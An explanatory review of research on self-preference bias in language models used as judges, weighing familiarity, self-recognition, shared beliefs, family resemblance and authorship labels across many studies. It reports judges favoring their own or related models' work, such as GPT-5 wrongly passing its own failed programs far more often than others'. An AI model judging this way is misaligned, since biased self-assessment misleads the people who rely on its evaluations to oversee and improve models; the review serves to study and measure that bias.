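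Human error could account for much of the measured bias. People voted for GPT-4 in about 88% of these pairs, so even a few careless votes would make up a large share of the votes against it. Suppose GPT-4's answer really was better in 93% of 10,000 pairs and voters chose the worse answer 7% of the time. Voters would then wrongly reject GPT-4's answer 651 times and rightly reject it 651 times. A perfect judge would agree with only half of these rejections but with more than 99% of the votes for GPT-4, so its measured bias would be about 0.49. The example is too simple, because real voters disagree partly over taste, but it shows that a score of 0.520 isn't necessarily evidence of a large bias.

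To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, or how unexpected the text was to the judge, for the six models where this was possible. Most of the six favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. A model's own text also tended to have lower perplexity for that model. The researchers concluded that self-preference may exist because judges prefer familiar text, and their own text is usually familiar.

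But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They added some Llama models to show that stronger judges also favor low perplexity, but those judges compared only other models' answers. One of the original six models, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation badly, since it favored low-perplexity text more than people did yet tended to underrate its own answers. The preference for low-perplexity text is also hard to interpret, because clear, correct writing may be both better and easier to predict.

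Later work supports a weaker version of the account. In Awuni and colleagues' study of model families, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family as to text from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61% but remained significant. The 61% can't be read as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because a third factor might make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to a judge, and the researchers measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

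Changing the style of the answers is a more direct test. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style while keeping their content. This reduced the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts and the panel's from 18.7 points to 7.2, which suggests that much of the model's apparent self-preference depended on how the text sounded. But the rewriting may also have made the two answers more equal in quality, which could also shrink the gap.

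### Whether the substitute answers are comparable

The claim that bad judging explains most self-preference depends on the substitutes being about as bad as the answers they replace. Roytburg and colleagues required only that both answers lose to the same opponent. But an answer can lose narrowly or badly, so a judge that prefers the substitute may be picking the better answer. This is especially a problem for tasks like summarization, in which other models decide which answer wins.

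The results for GPT-4 suggest that this happened. On two sets of news articles, GPT-4 was 18 and 23 points less likely to choose its own losing summary than a substitute. Better substitutes are a simpler explanation for this than a strong bias against its own writing, since the substitutes came from newer models (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B). If the substitutes were better, the baseline was too high and could have hidden a real preference.

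Some evidence suggests that the substitutes were comparable overall. When a judge won often against an opponent, the models that wrote its substitutes tended to win often too (a correlation of 0.85). Removing substitutes written by models from the judge's own family made little difference, although a judge might be expected to favor answers from related models.

Roytburg and colleagues also tried two stricter matching methods on mathematics, facts and code. One used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They concluded that their findings held, but the estimates for individual models changed a good deal. Llama-3.3-70B's average surplus was 4.4 points with all substitutes, 13.5 with the same wrong answer and 2.1 with the two closest models. Qwen2.5-72B's was 12.8 with all substitutes and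 about 8 with either stricter method.

Matching the wrong answer is especially useful because a judge that believes the mistake should then favor both answers equally. Something else must therefore explain Qwen2.5-72B's remaining 8 points, and it may be the wording or the steps of the solution.

### Averages near zero

An overall figure like 10.4% can hide bias in individual models, because judges that disfavor their own answers offset judges that favor them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the two almost completely cancelled out.

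Researchers had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions, and two stronger models score each answer out of 10. They counted two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones. They recorded how often it chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when comparing two other models' work.

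LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, because it consistently chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it did so only 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favored themselves, nine significantly disfavored themselves, and three did neither. The average of the 20 scores is less than 0.02, which on its own would suggest no bias.

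The pairs may not have been as equal as the method requires. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. However, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the equal and unequal labels on deliberately difficult cases.

The baseline also does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It counts each pair of outside answers both ways round, so a judge that always chooses the longer one will choose the designated answer half the time. A judge that likes long answers would therefore still get a positive score if it writes long answers and a negative score if it writes short ones. The method shows that an average can hide real differences between models, but those differences may still come from style.

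Some null results hold for individual model families too. After subtracting human ratings of the answers and the consensus of judges from other families, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference in any of three families. The largest estimate was 0.035 standard deviations, against the family's own answers.

Other recent results are much harder to dismiss. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When programs failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have wrongly passed its own as those of unrelated models. On a set of simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges were about equally likely to wrongly pass their own failed work and that of unrelated models, and only two were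 significantly more likely to pass their own.

A ratio of 20 can reflect a very low base rate. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it must rarely have passed other models' failed work. Its own failures are also likely to involve harder problems and subtler mistakes than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but GPT-5 may also misinterpret a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it.

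*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all eight of the recent models it tested. The models answered 620 medical questions from practicing US physicians, and each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. The models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the others did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the weakest, at 0.32.

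Comparing how different judges rank the same answer keeps a strong model from looking biased just because it writes well. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and it placed them just under one place higher than those judges did. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the other models' rankings are the only standard, and a judge that disagrees with them could be right.

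Random judging error could still explain the smallest effects. A judge that ranks partly at random will place weak answers, including its own, nearer the middle than they deserve. The two Qwen models had the weakest answers in the group, so random error would make them seem to favor themselves. It would make Claude Opus 5 seem to disfavor itself, because its answers were near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were near the middle on average, where random error has little effect, so it can't explain the model's self-preference of almost three places. Familiarity might explain it, since the judges read the answers in their original wording and could recognize a style they liked without recognizing it as their own.

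## Whether a model favors unlabeled text because it wrote it

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers almost three places higher than other judges did, without being told which answers were its own. A model judging unlabeled text can identify the author only from the text itself, such as its wording, layout and claims. On the self-recognition account, the judge recognizes from these features that it wrote the text and rates it higher as a result. On the rival account, the judge rates the text higher because it likes the style, thinks the text is good or agrees with it, and would rate the same words just as highly if another model had written them.

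Suppose a teacher marks anonymous essays, one of them by her daughter. She may recognize the handwriting and mark that essay generously. Or she may give it a high mark because it makes the same arguments she makes at dinner, without wondering who wrote it. The mark alone doesn't show which happened, but typing out the essays or changing the arguments might. Researchers have tried similar tests on models.

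### Training models to recognize their own summaries

The self-recognition account goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked in separate queries which it preferred and which it had written. For each question, the score is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

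Before any training, GPT-4 scored 0.67 and 0.75 for recognition on the two collections, and 0.71 and 0.91 for preference. Llama 2's scores were all within 0.02 of 0.5. Human raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%, so quality probably explains only part of GPT-4's preference. However, its preference scores also include comparisons with human-written summaries. All three models favored their own summaries most in those comparisons, which a general preference for machine-written text could explain.

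Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. If recognition causes preference, a model that gets better at recognizing its own text should also prefer it more. For comparison, they trained the same models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer of two summaries. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail articles after training on other CNN/DailyMail articles.

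| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two scores rise and fall together in every row. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between recognition and preference isn't a side effect of training. But the rows for length and vowels suggest another explanation. After learning to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 usually denied having written its own summaries and usually preferred the alternatives, though its training included nothing about authorship. It probably kept picking the longer summary whatever the question, and its own summaries were probably shorter. A model that has learned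 to answer "which did you write?" may likewise give the same answer to "which do you prefer?", since both prompts show two summaries and ask for a 1 or a 2. Recognition and preference would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

The results for Llama 2 are also puzzling. The paper reports that the model passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but in the full table of scores, the trained model's recognition score is only 0.45 on XSum and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail, in each case after training on that same dataset.

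Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis, and they distinguish two versions of it. The first is that models that are better at recognizing their own text show more self-preference. The second is that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognizes that summary. Even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the same XSum summaries that it identified as its own (a rank correlation of 0.41), but a third factor, such as a summary's clarity, could have produced both answers. The researchers suggest rewording text to make it harder for models to recognize, then checking whether the preference falls.

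### Changing the wording and changing the answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, then later judged its answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, so any self-preference was harmful. Here too, judges tended to favor the answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

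They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This led judges to choose the correct rival answer more often. For example, Mistral-Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 27% to 34%, and Kimi K2's from 29% to 32%. The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. Human raters compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality, and the same changes affected judges' choices much less when neither answer was their own.

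The self-recognition account predicts this result, but familiarity would produce it too. Replacing the judge's own words with synonyms probably made the text less predictable to that judge in particular. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on small changes to a text having an unusually large effect on its perplexity for the model that wrote it.

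Some of the recognition scores are also hard to reconcile with the self-recognition account. Mistral-Small identified its own answer only 8% of the time before the change and 7% after it, yet its self-preference fell more than that of the other three models. In another test, Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite Llama-3.3-70B's programs in a different style without changing what they did. Llama then chose GPT-3.5's correct program over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23%, while its recognition of its own programs stayed at about 14%. That test seems to rest on only 22 comparisons. A judge might also respond to its own style without being able to identify the text as its own when asked.

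Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges' self-preference rose, though it should have dropped if style were all they recognized or liked. They also got better at saying which answer was theirs. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, since the judge still agrees with one answer and disagrees with the other when the difference in style is gone.

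If they are right, a correct answer to "which did you write?" may be weaker evidence of self-recognition than it seems. A judge that thinks the answer is B can work out, without recognizing its own prose, that it probably wrote the answer arguing for B, just as the teacher could guess which essay came from her own home. But a judge might also paraphrase an answer badly when it thinks the answer is wrong. The human raters checked the synonyms, but a full paraphrase could damage an answer much more.

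Mahbub and Feng also tried to put a judge's preference for its own style in conflict with its belief about the answer. They had the judge write a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival write a reason for the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges now chose the correct option more often, which Mahbub and Feng interpreted as the judges preferring their own writing strongly enough to override their original choice. The two weaker judges kept their wrong option even more often when it came with the rival's reasoning. But stronger models probably write better reasons, and most of the weaker judges' rivals were stronger models, so judges that simply followed the more convincing reason would have behaved the same way.

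### GPT-5 and its failed programs

Shared belief should matter a great deal when a judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is correct, as in Pombal and colleagues' tests of computer programs, where GPT-5 had its ratio of 20. The table shows the two error rates behind that ratio and those of some other judges.

| Judge | Wrongly passed its own failed tests | Wrongly passed unrelated models' failed tests | Ratio | Difference (points) |
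|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of its own 337 failed tests, a rate 36 points higher than its rate for other models' failed tests. The difference would be the same if the two rates were 46% and 10%, but the ratio would be under 5. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger difference than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a smaller ratio, because it passed most failed tests regardless of which model wrote the program. GPT-5 favored itself more than any of the other 11 judges did by either measure.

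The 337 failures may come from far fewer mistakes, since one misreading of a problem can make a program fail many tests. Pombal and colleagues treat every test as a separate case when they calculate the confidence interval for the ratio, so their interval of roughly 17 to 25 is probably too narrow.

Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and a given rival had failed. On those tests, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Qwen3-235B's, and about 5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This comparison doesn't control for how subtle the mistakes were.

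Pombal and colleagues looked for the cause of self-preference in nine other judges with public weights. They first compared each judge's own output with output by other models that was about as predictable to it. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own as other models'. The ratio was 1.03 for answers to medical questions and 0.94 for simple writing instructions. Familiarity might therefore explain what little self-preference there was on medical questions and writing instructions, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain it on code.

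The judges also had to say whether they had written each output. When they identified a failed program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass it as they were to pass unrelated models' failures. When they didn't identify it as theirs, the ratio was only 0.72. On medical answers, the two ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. The self-recognition account predicts such a split, but so does the idea that judges tend to say good work is theirs. A judge that mistook a faulty program for a working one would then both pass it and claim it.

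### Claiming the better text

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested whether models identify text as their own because they judge it to be good. In separate queries, they asked models which of two texts they had written and which was better. How often a model rated its own text as better accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognized that text, depending on the type of task. When models saw one text at a time, this relationship was weaker and much less consistent.

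Models recognized their own text well when the alternative came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In one version of the test with pairs, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points the model led the other model in Arena rating, which is based on people's votes. A model that couldn't recognize its own text would be right half the time, so a model that does worse must pick the stronger model's text as its own more often than it picks the text it wrote.

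Differences in quality don't fully explain how well models recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its text against a rival with the same rating. The estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations (some models appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning), and clearly above chance for 17. This suggests some real ability to recognize their own writing, but the study didn't control for answer length or accuracy, which can differ even between models with equal ratings.

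A strong model can claim the better of two texts without self-serving bias, because the better one probably is its own. By the same reasoning, a weak model should claim the worse one, but the weak models don't seem to have done so. They may lack information about how they rank. Or they may be relying on the association between self and good that Lehr and colleagues describe, in which case a favorable opinion of a text would help produce the recognition instead of resulting from it.

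Both recognition and self-preference are stronger when a model compares two texts than when it assesses one. St. Amand and colleagues found this for recognition, and Pombal and colleagues found it for self-preference when they compared pairwise judgments with pass-or-fail verdicts. A direct comparison may help a judge identify its own work. Alternatively, a slight preference for one style may decide a comparison even when the judge would pass both texts if it saw them separately.

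Training can change which text a model identifies as its own without changing the text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to claim text by Qwen3-30B. When it then ranked several models' answers to general requests, it placed Qwen3-30B's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen3-30B, trained to claim text by GPT-OSS-120B, ranked GPT-OSS-120B's answers 0.33 places higher. When trained instead to recognize their own text, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B ranked their own answers as much as 0.76 and 0.45 places higher, respectively, but Llama 3.1 8B more often ranked its own answers lower.

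This is some of the best evidence that identifying text as one's own can affect a verdict, because the model favored the text it had been trained to identify as its own rather than the text it had written. The problem with the length training still applies, though less strongly. GPT-OSS-20B had learned to choose text in Qwen's style when asked about two answers, and it may have carried that habit into the ranking. The effect was largest when the training most resembled the judging task. A good control would be to train a model to identify Qwen's text by a label unrelated to the model, such as "text from the second archive." If this raised Qwen's answers in the ranking just as much, then identifying the text as its own would not have contributed to the effect.

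### Flattering faces and familiar faces

People also see themselves as better looking than they are, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off*, which reports on a 2008 study called "Mirror, Mirror on the Wall." In the study, Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch altered photographs of people's faces to make them more attractive. According to *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, which reviews the study, people were more likely to pick a more attractive version of their face as the real one, and the size of this bias correlated with measures of self-worth. They also recognized the flattering versions fastest, which suggests that they didn't arrive at the pleasant answer by reasoning.

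Models that claim the better text resemble Epley and Whitchurch's participants, but only to a degree. The participants chose between versions of their own face and made small errors in a flattering direction, whereas the models claimed text that somebody else had written. The correlation with self-worth also gives some reason to think that self-regard influenced people's choices, but St. Amand and colleagues measured nothing comparable in models. Someone could do so by checking whether the models that most strongly associate their own name with praise also most often claim a stronger model's text.

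Psychologists who study faces have also had to separate the effect of self from that of familiarity. People spot their own face in a crowd faster than a stranger's, but they have also seen it far more often. *Cultural modulation effects on the self-face advantage* reports an experiment in which people found a friend's face about as quickly as their own, so the advantage may come from familiarity alone. *Self-face and emotional faces* cites studies against this explanation, in which brain activity differed between people's own faces and those of the people closest to them. Both could be right, because a difference in brain activity doesn't necessarily make people find a face faster.

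A similar control for models would use text that the judge didn't write but that is as familiar to it as its own. Text from closely related models comes close to this.

### Favoring related models

Several studies have found that models acting as judges favor text by other models in their family as well as their own. Models in the same family, such as successive versions of Claude, often share training data and methods and may write alike. If judges favored their own text but not text by other models in their family, that would be good evidence for self-recognition.

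*Play Favorites* estimated the two preferences together. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and trained human raters scored the same answers. In simplified form, the equation is:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it is a relative's)

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The terms γ and λ are the extra credit a judge gives to its own answers and its relatives' answers, respectively, when people rated the answers equally. GPT and Claude judges gave their relatives extra credit, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Those two older models gave almost no extra credit to their own answers, even though the Claude family as a whole favored relatives, which self-recognition can't easily explain. The paper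 suggests that related models may share an "evaluation lens," meaning similar standards.

Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about 6 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed programs as those of unrelated models, but about 9 times as likely to wrongly pass those of GPT-5, a related model. If GPT-oss-120B favored programs because it wrote them, it should not have favored GPT-5's more. GPT-5's mistakes are probably subtler, which may explain some of this, and the two models may also misread the same problems.

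Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families they tested favored answers from models in their own family, then checked whether those answers were simply better. They added the verdicts of two human raters, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, for the pairs on which the raters agreed. The family preference stayed about the same size. Llama judges had the weakest preference of the four families, whereas *Play Favorites* found none in slightly older Llama models.

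In the study, how predictable a text was to the judge predicted which answers the judge supported, but a general measure of how alike two models' texts were in meaning and style did not. If similarity is the cause, it is probably similarity in details such as word choice and phrasing rather than broad resemblance.

Favoring relatives might also resemble people favoring their own group. In experiments that Henri Tajfel ran around 1970, schoolboys gave more money to boys in their own group than to others, even when the groups were based on a trivial preference, such as which of two painters they liked. The boys knew each recipient's group and almost nothing else about him. The judges in the family studies had whole texts to read but weren't told where they came from, so to favor their own group they would first have had to identify which texts belonged to it.

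Models don't seem to be good at recognizing which model wrote a text. St. Amand and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bai and others in which ten leading models tried to identify the source of texts. The models tended to name well-known model families regardless of the real source, and most did little better than chance when they had to choose among many possible authors. A judge could still detect that a text came from a related model without being able to name the family, but a simpler explanation is that the judge favors the text for the same reasons that it would write something similar.

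Other evidence also suggests that similarity matters. For Liu and colleagues' T5 evaluators, shared training data mattered more than belonging to the same model family. Pombal and colleagues cite research by Li and others in which judges favored models trained on text the judges had generated. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Goel and others in which judges favored models that functioned similarly to themselves.

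Even judges from different model families share some errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that the programs of all 12 models had failed, and compared the verdicts of five judges from different families. The judges agreed more than chance would predict about which of these failures to mark as passes (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

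## Whether naming the author changes a model's verdict on the same work

When researchers compare a model's verdicts on its own text and on someone else's, both the text and the author differ. A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only who the model is told wrote it. Suppose a model gives a poem 7 out of 10 when told it wrote the poem itself, and 6 when told another model did. The poem is just as good, familiar and easy to agree with both times, so the extra point must come from the label. If the label also adds a point to a poem the model didn't write, the model can't be favoring that poem because it recognizes its own style.

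If a judge scores the same work higher when it is labeled as the judge's own, that is the most direct evidence that the judge favors work for being its own. But a well-known model's name may also raise or lower any judge's expectations, so the wording of the label matters.

### Story elements instead of stories

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without labels on work that contained no model's writing. Ten models each picked the 20 story elements they considered most useful for a single story from a pool of 200, and did this 30 times. Each element was a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling.

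Every sentence came from the shared pool, so style couldn't reveal the author, but the choice of sentences still could in principle. A simple program that compared each selection with the others identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 hardly distinguished between selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. Without those two judges, the average was 0.003 points.

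A judge that scores everything alike, like one that scores at random, can appear to favor itself when its own work is weak, so there was good reason to leave these two out. Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average was again 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so the true average could easily have been zero. Self-preference varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some models may have favored themselves even though there was no clear tendency across the group.

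Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the models often departed from their own earlier choices. On average, two selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 11 or 12 of their 20 elements, but two by Mistral Large 3 shared only about 3, when chance alone would give 2, so Mistral's own selections were hardly familiar to it. The result shows that self-preference can disappear when there is no prose to judge, as one would expect if prose style usually causes it.

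### "Your own selection"

For the labeled test, Chae and colleagues paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about the same. They showed the judge one selection at a time, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model." Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

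| Who really made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while who actually wrote the work made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores when the work was labeled as their own. Since the labels named no model, reputation can't explain the result.

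Six of the ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were unlabeled, and lower when they were labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them for both. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28, so most of the gap between the two labels came from lower scores for work credited to another model.

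This could be rivalry, or the judges could be marking down machine work in general. The label "another language model" makes machine authorship explicit, while "your own" only implies it, so a general bias against machine work would lead to harsher verdicts under the first label. A third label crediting a person would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled test with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, labeling proposals as the judge's own work raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. If the judge had a general bias toward its own work, feasibility should have risen too. Perhaps the label made the proposals seem bolder and therefore harder to carry out.

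### When the label is a famous name

An earlier experiment, reported in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), used real model names. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best of the three posts for each title, with the posts labeled with no names, true names or swapped names. The table shows how often each model chose its own post.

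| Judge | No names | Under its own name | Under a rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as Gemini |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as ChatGPT, 18% as Gemini |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as Claude |

With no names shown, all three judges chose their own posts more often than the one-third expected from guessing. When the true names were shown, Claude chose its own posts 13 points more often, but ChatGPT also chose Claude's posts 11 points more often. Evidently, Claude's name made its posts more appealing to both judges, and Gemini's name made its posts less appealing to all three, including Gemini. Other judges therefore shared the shifts that seemed to show self-preference in Claude and harsh self-criticism in Gemini.

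A name's reputation can look like self-preference. If every judge model rates work higher under the name "Claude" because of its reputation, Claude will favor work with its own name on it even if it has no preference for itself. To detect self-preference, researchers have to compare how a judge responds to its own name with how other judges respond to that name.

Saraf and colleagues also write that judges favored posts they believed to be their own, but two of their main examples, Gemini's 51% and Claude's 54%, are for posts that the judges had written but that carried a rival's name. The swaps also changed all three names at once. When Claude's post appeared as Gemini's, ChatGPT's post appeared as Claude's, so the fall to 18% combines the effects of losing a well-regarded name, gaining a poorly regarded one, and competing with a post that now carried Claude's name.

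*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) avoided this by having judges score one document at a time. Popov wrote four documents without AI help and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude." Three recent models scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. In a second study, the judges scored 90 texts written by models from the same three families.

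| Judge | Own name compared with rivals' names, on Popov's documents | Lean toward its own family's texts, with no name | Own name compared with rivals' names, on its own family's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The GPT and Gemini judges favored their own family's texts even when no author was named, and adding their own names increased this preference by a much smaller amount. Claude disfavored its own family's texts, and adding its name made no significant difference.

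The average effects are small, but some individual documents show larger ones. Claude scored one of Popov's documents 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower. A consistent preference for itself should have shifted both scores in the same direction. All three judges scored model-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names, which supports the suspicion that attributing a text to "another language model" itself affects the score.

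Human reviewers also respond to names. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and others in which referees judged the same paper more novel, relevant and clear when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

### Medical answers with the names revealed

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges strongly favored their own answers even without labels, and even though they were told not to guess which model had written each answer. The scoring criteria don't seem to have caused this. When the researchers removed the criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, judges still placed their own answers 1.26 places higher than other judges did.

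The preference also appeared, at about half the size, when the models acted as doctors in 200 conversations with a simulated patient. Judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations went from the best of the eight after two turns to the worst after eight turns, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

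Ansari and colleagues then told the judges which model had written each answer to 200 of the medical questions. The judges' self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, and GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed, from 2.98 places to 2.90. If self-preference came from judges recognizing their own answers, naming the models should have increased it.

This result is weaker evidence against the self-recognition account than it seems. A judge that had already recognized its own answer would get no new information from seeing its name on it. All the labels were also true, so the experiment doesn't show what a judge would do with a rival's answer labeled with the judge's name. And a label can identify an answer as the judge's own only if the judge recognizes its own name. The list contained two GPT models, and a judge might identify itself as a GPT without identifying which one. Still, the judges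 showed most of the preference before they saw the labels, so labels can't be its main cause.

### Why the results differ

The blind results are fairly easy to reconcile. The medical judges read full answers in their original wording, whereas the judges in Chae and colleagues' study had no original wording to prefer. It is harder to explain why the label "your own selection" raised scores while the medical labels did not.

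Labels may matter more when a judge has little else to judge by. Nobody can say for certain whether 20 loose story elements deserve a 4 or a 5, but a medical answer contains claims that a judge can assess. Chae and colleagues' results fit this idea. Their label moved scores by about 7% of the scale's range for story elements, but only about 2% for research proposals, which give a judge much more to read.

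The wording of the labels probably matters too, but labeling work "your own" doesn't always make the judge favor it more. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Labeling the earlier answers as the model's own or a peer's pushed models toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On medical questions, one Qwen model adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the two figures were almost equal.

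Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the opposite when they asked models about the latitudes of cities. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers credited it to another model. But the models gave opposing advice much more weight than Bayes's rule would justify, and the researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made them too deferential. Unlike a request to score a single piece of work, a debate invites this kind of deference.

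How authorship is indicated may also affect a model's ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Attribution Bias* that telling a model outright that it produced something barely changes its ratings, while implying it through the layout of the conversation changes them much more.

The difference between scoring and comparing doesn't explain the conflicting results well on its own. Other studies found stronger self-preference when judges compared texts side by side, so the labels should have had more effect in the medical rankings, where judges saw all eight answers together. However, a judge that sees its own name in a list of competitors might detect a test for favoritism.

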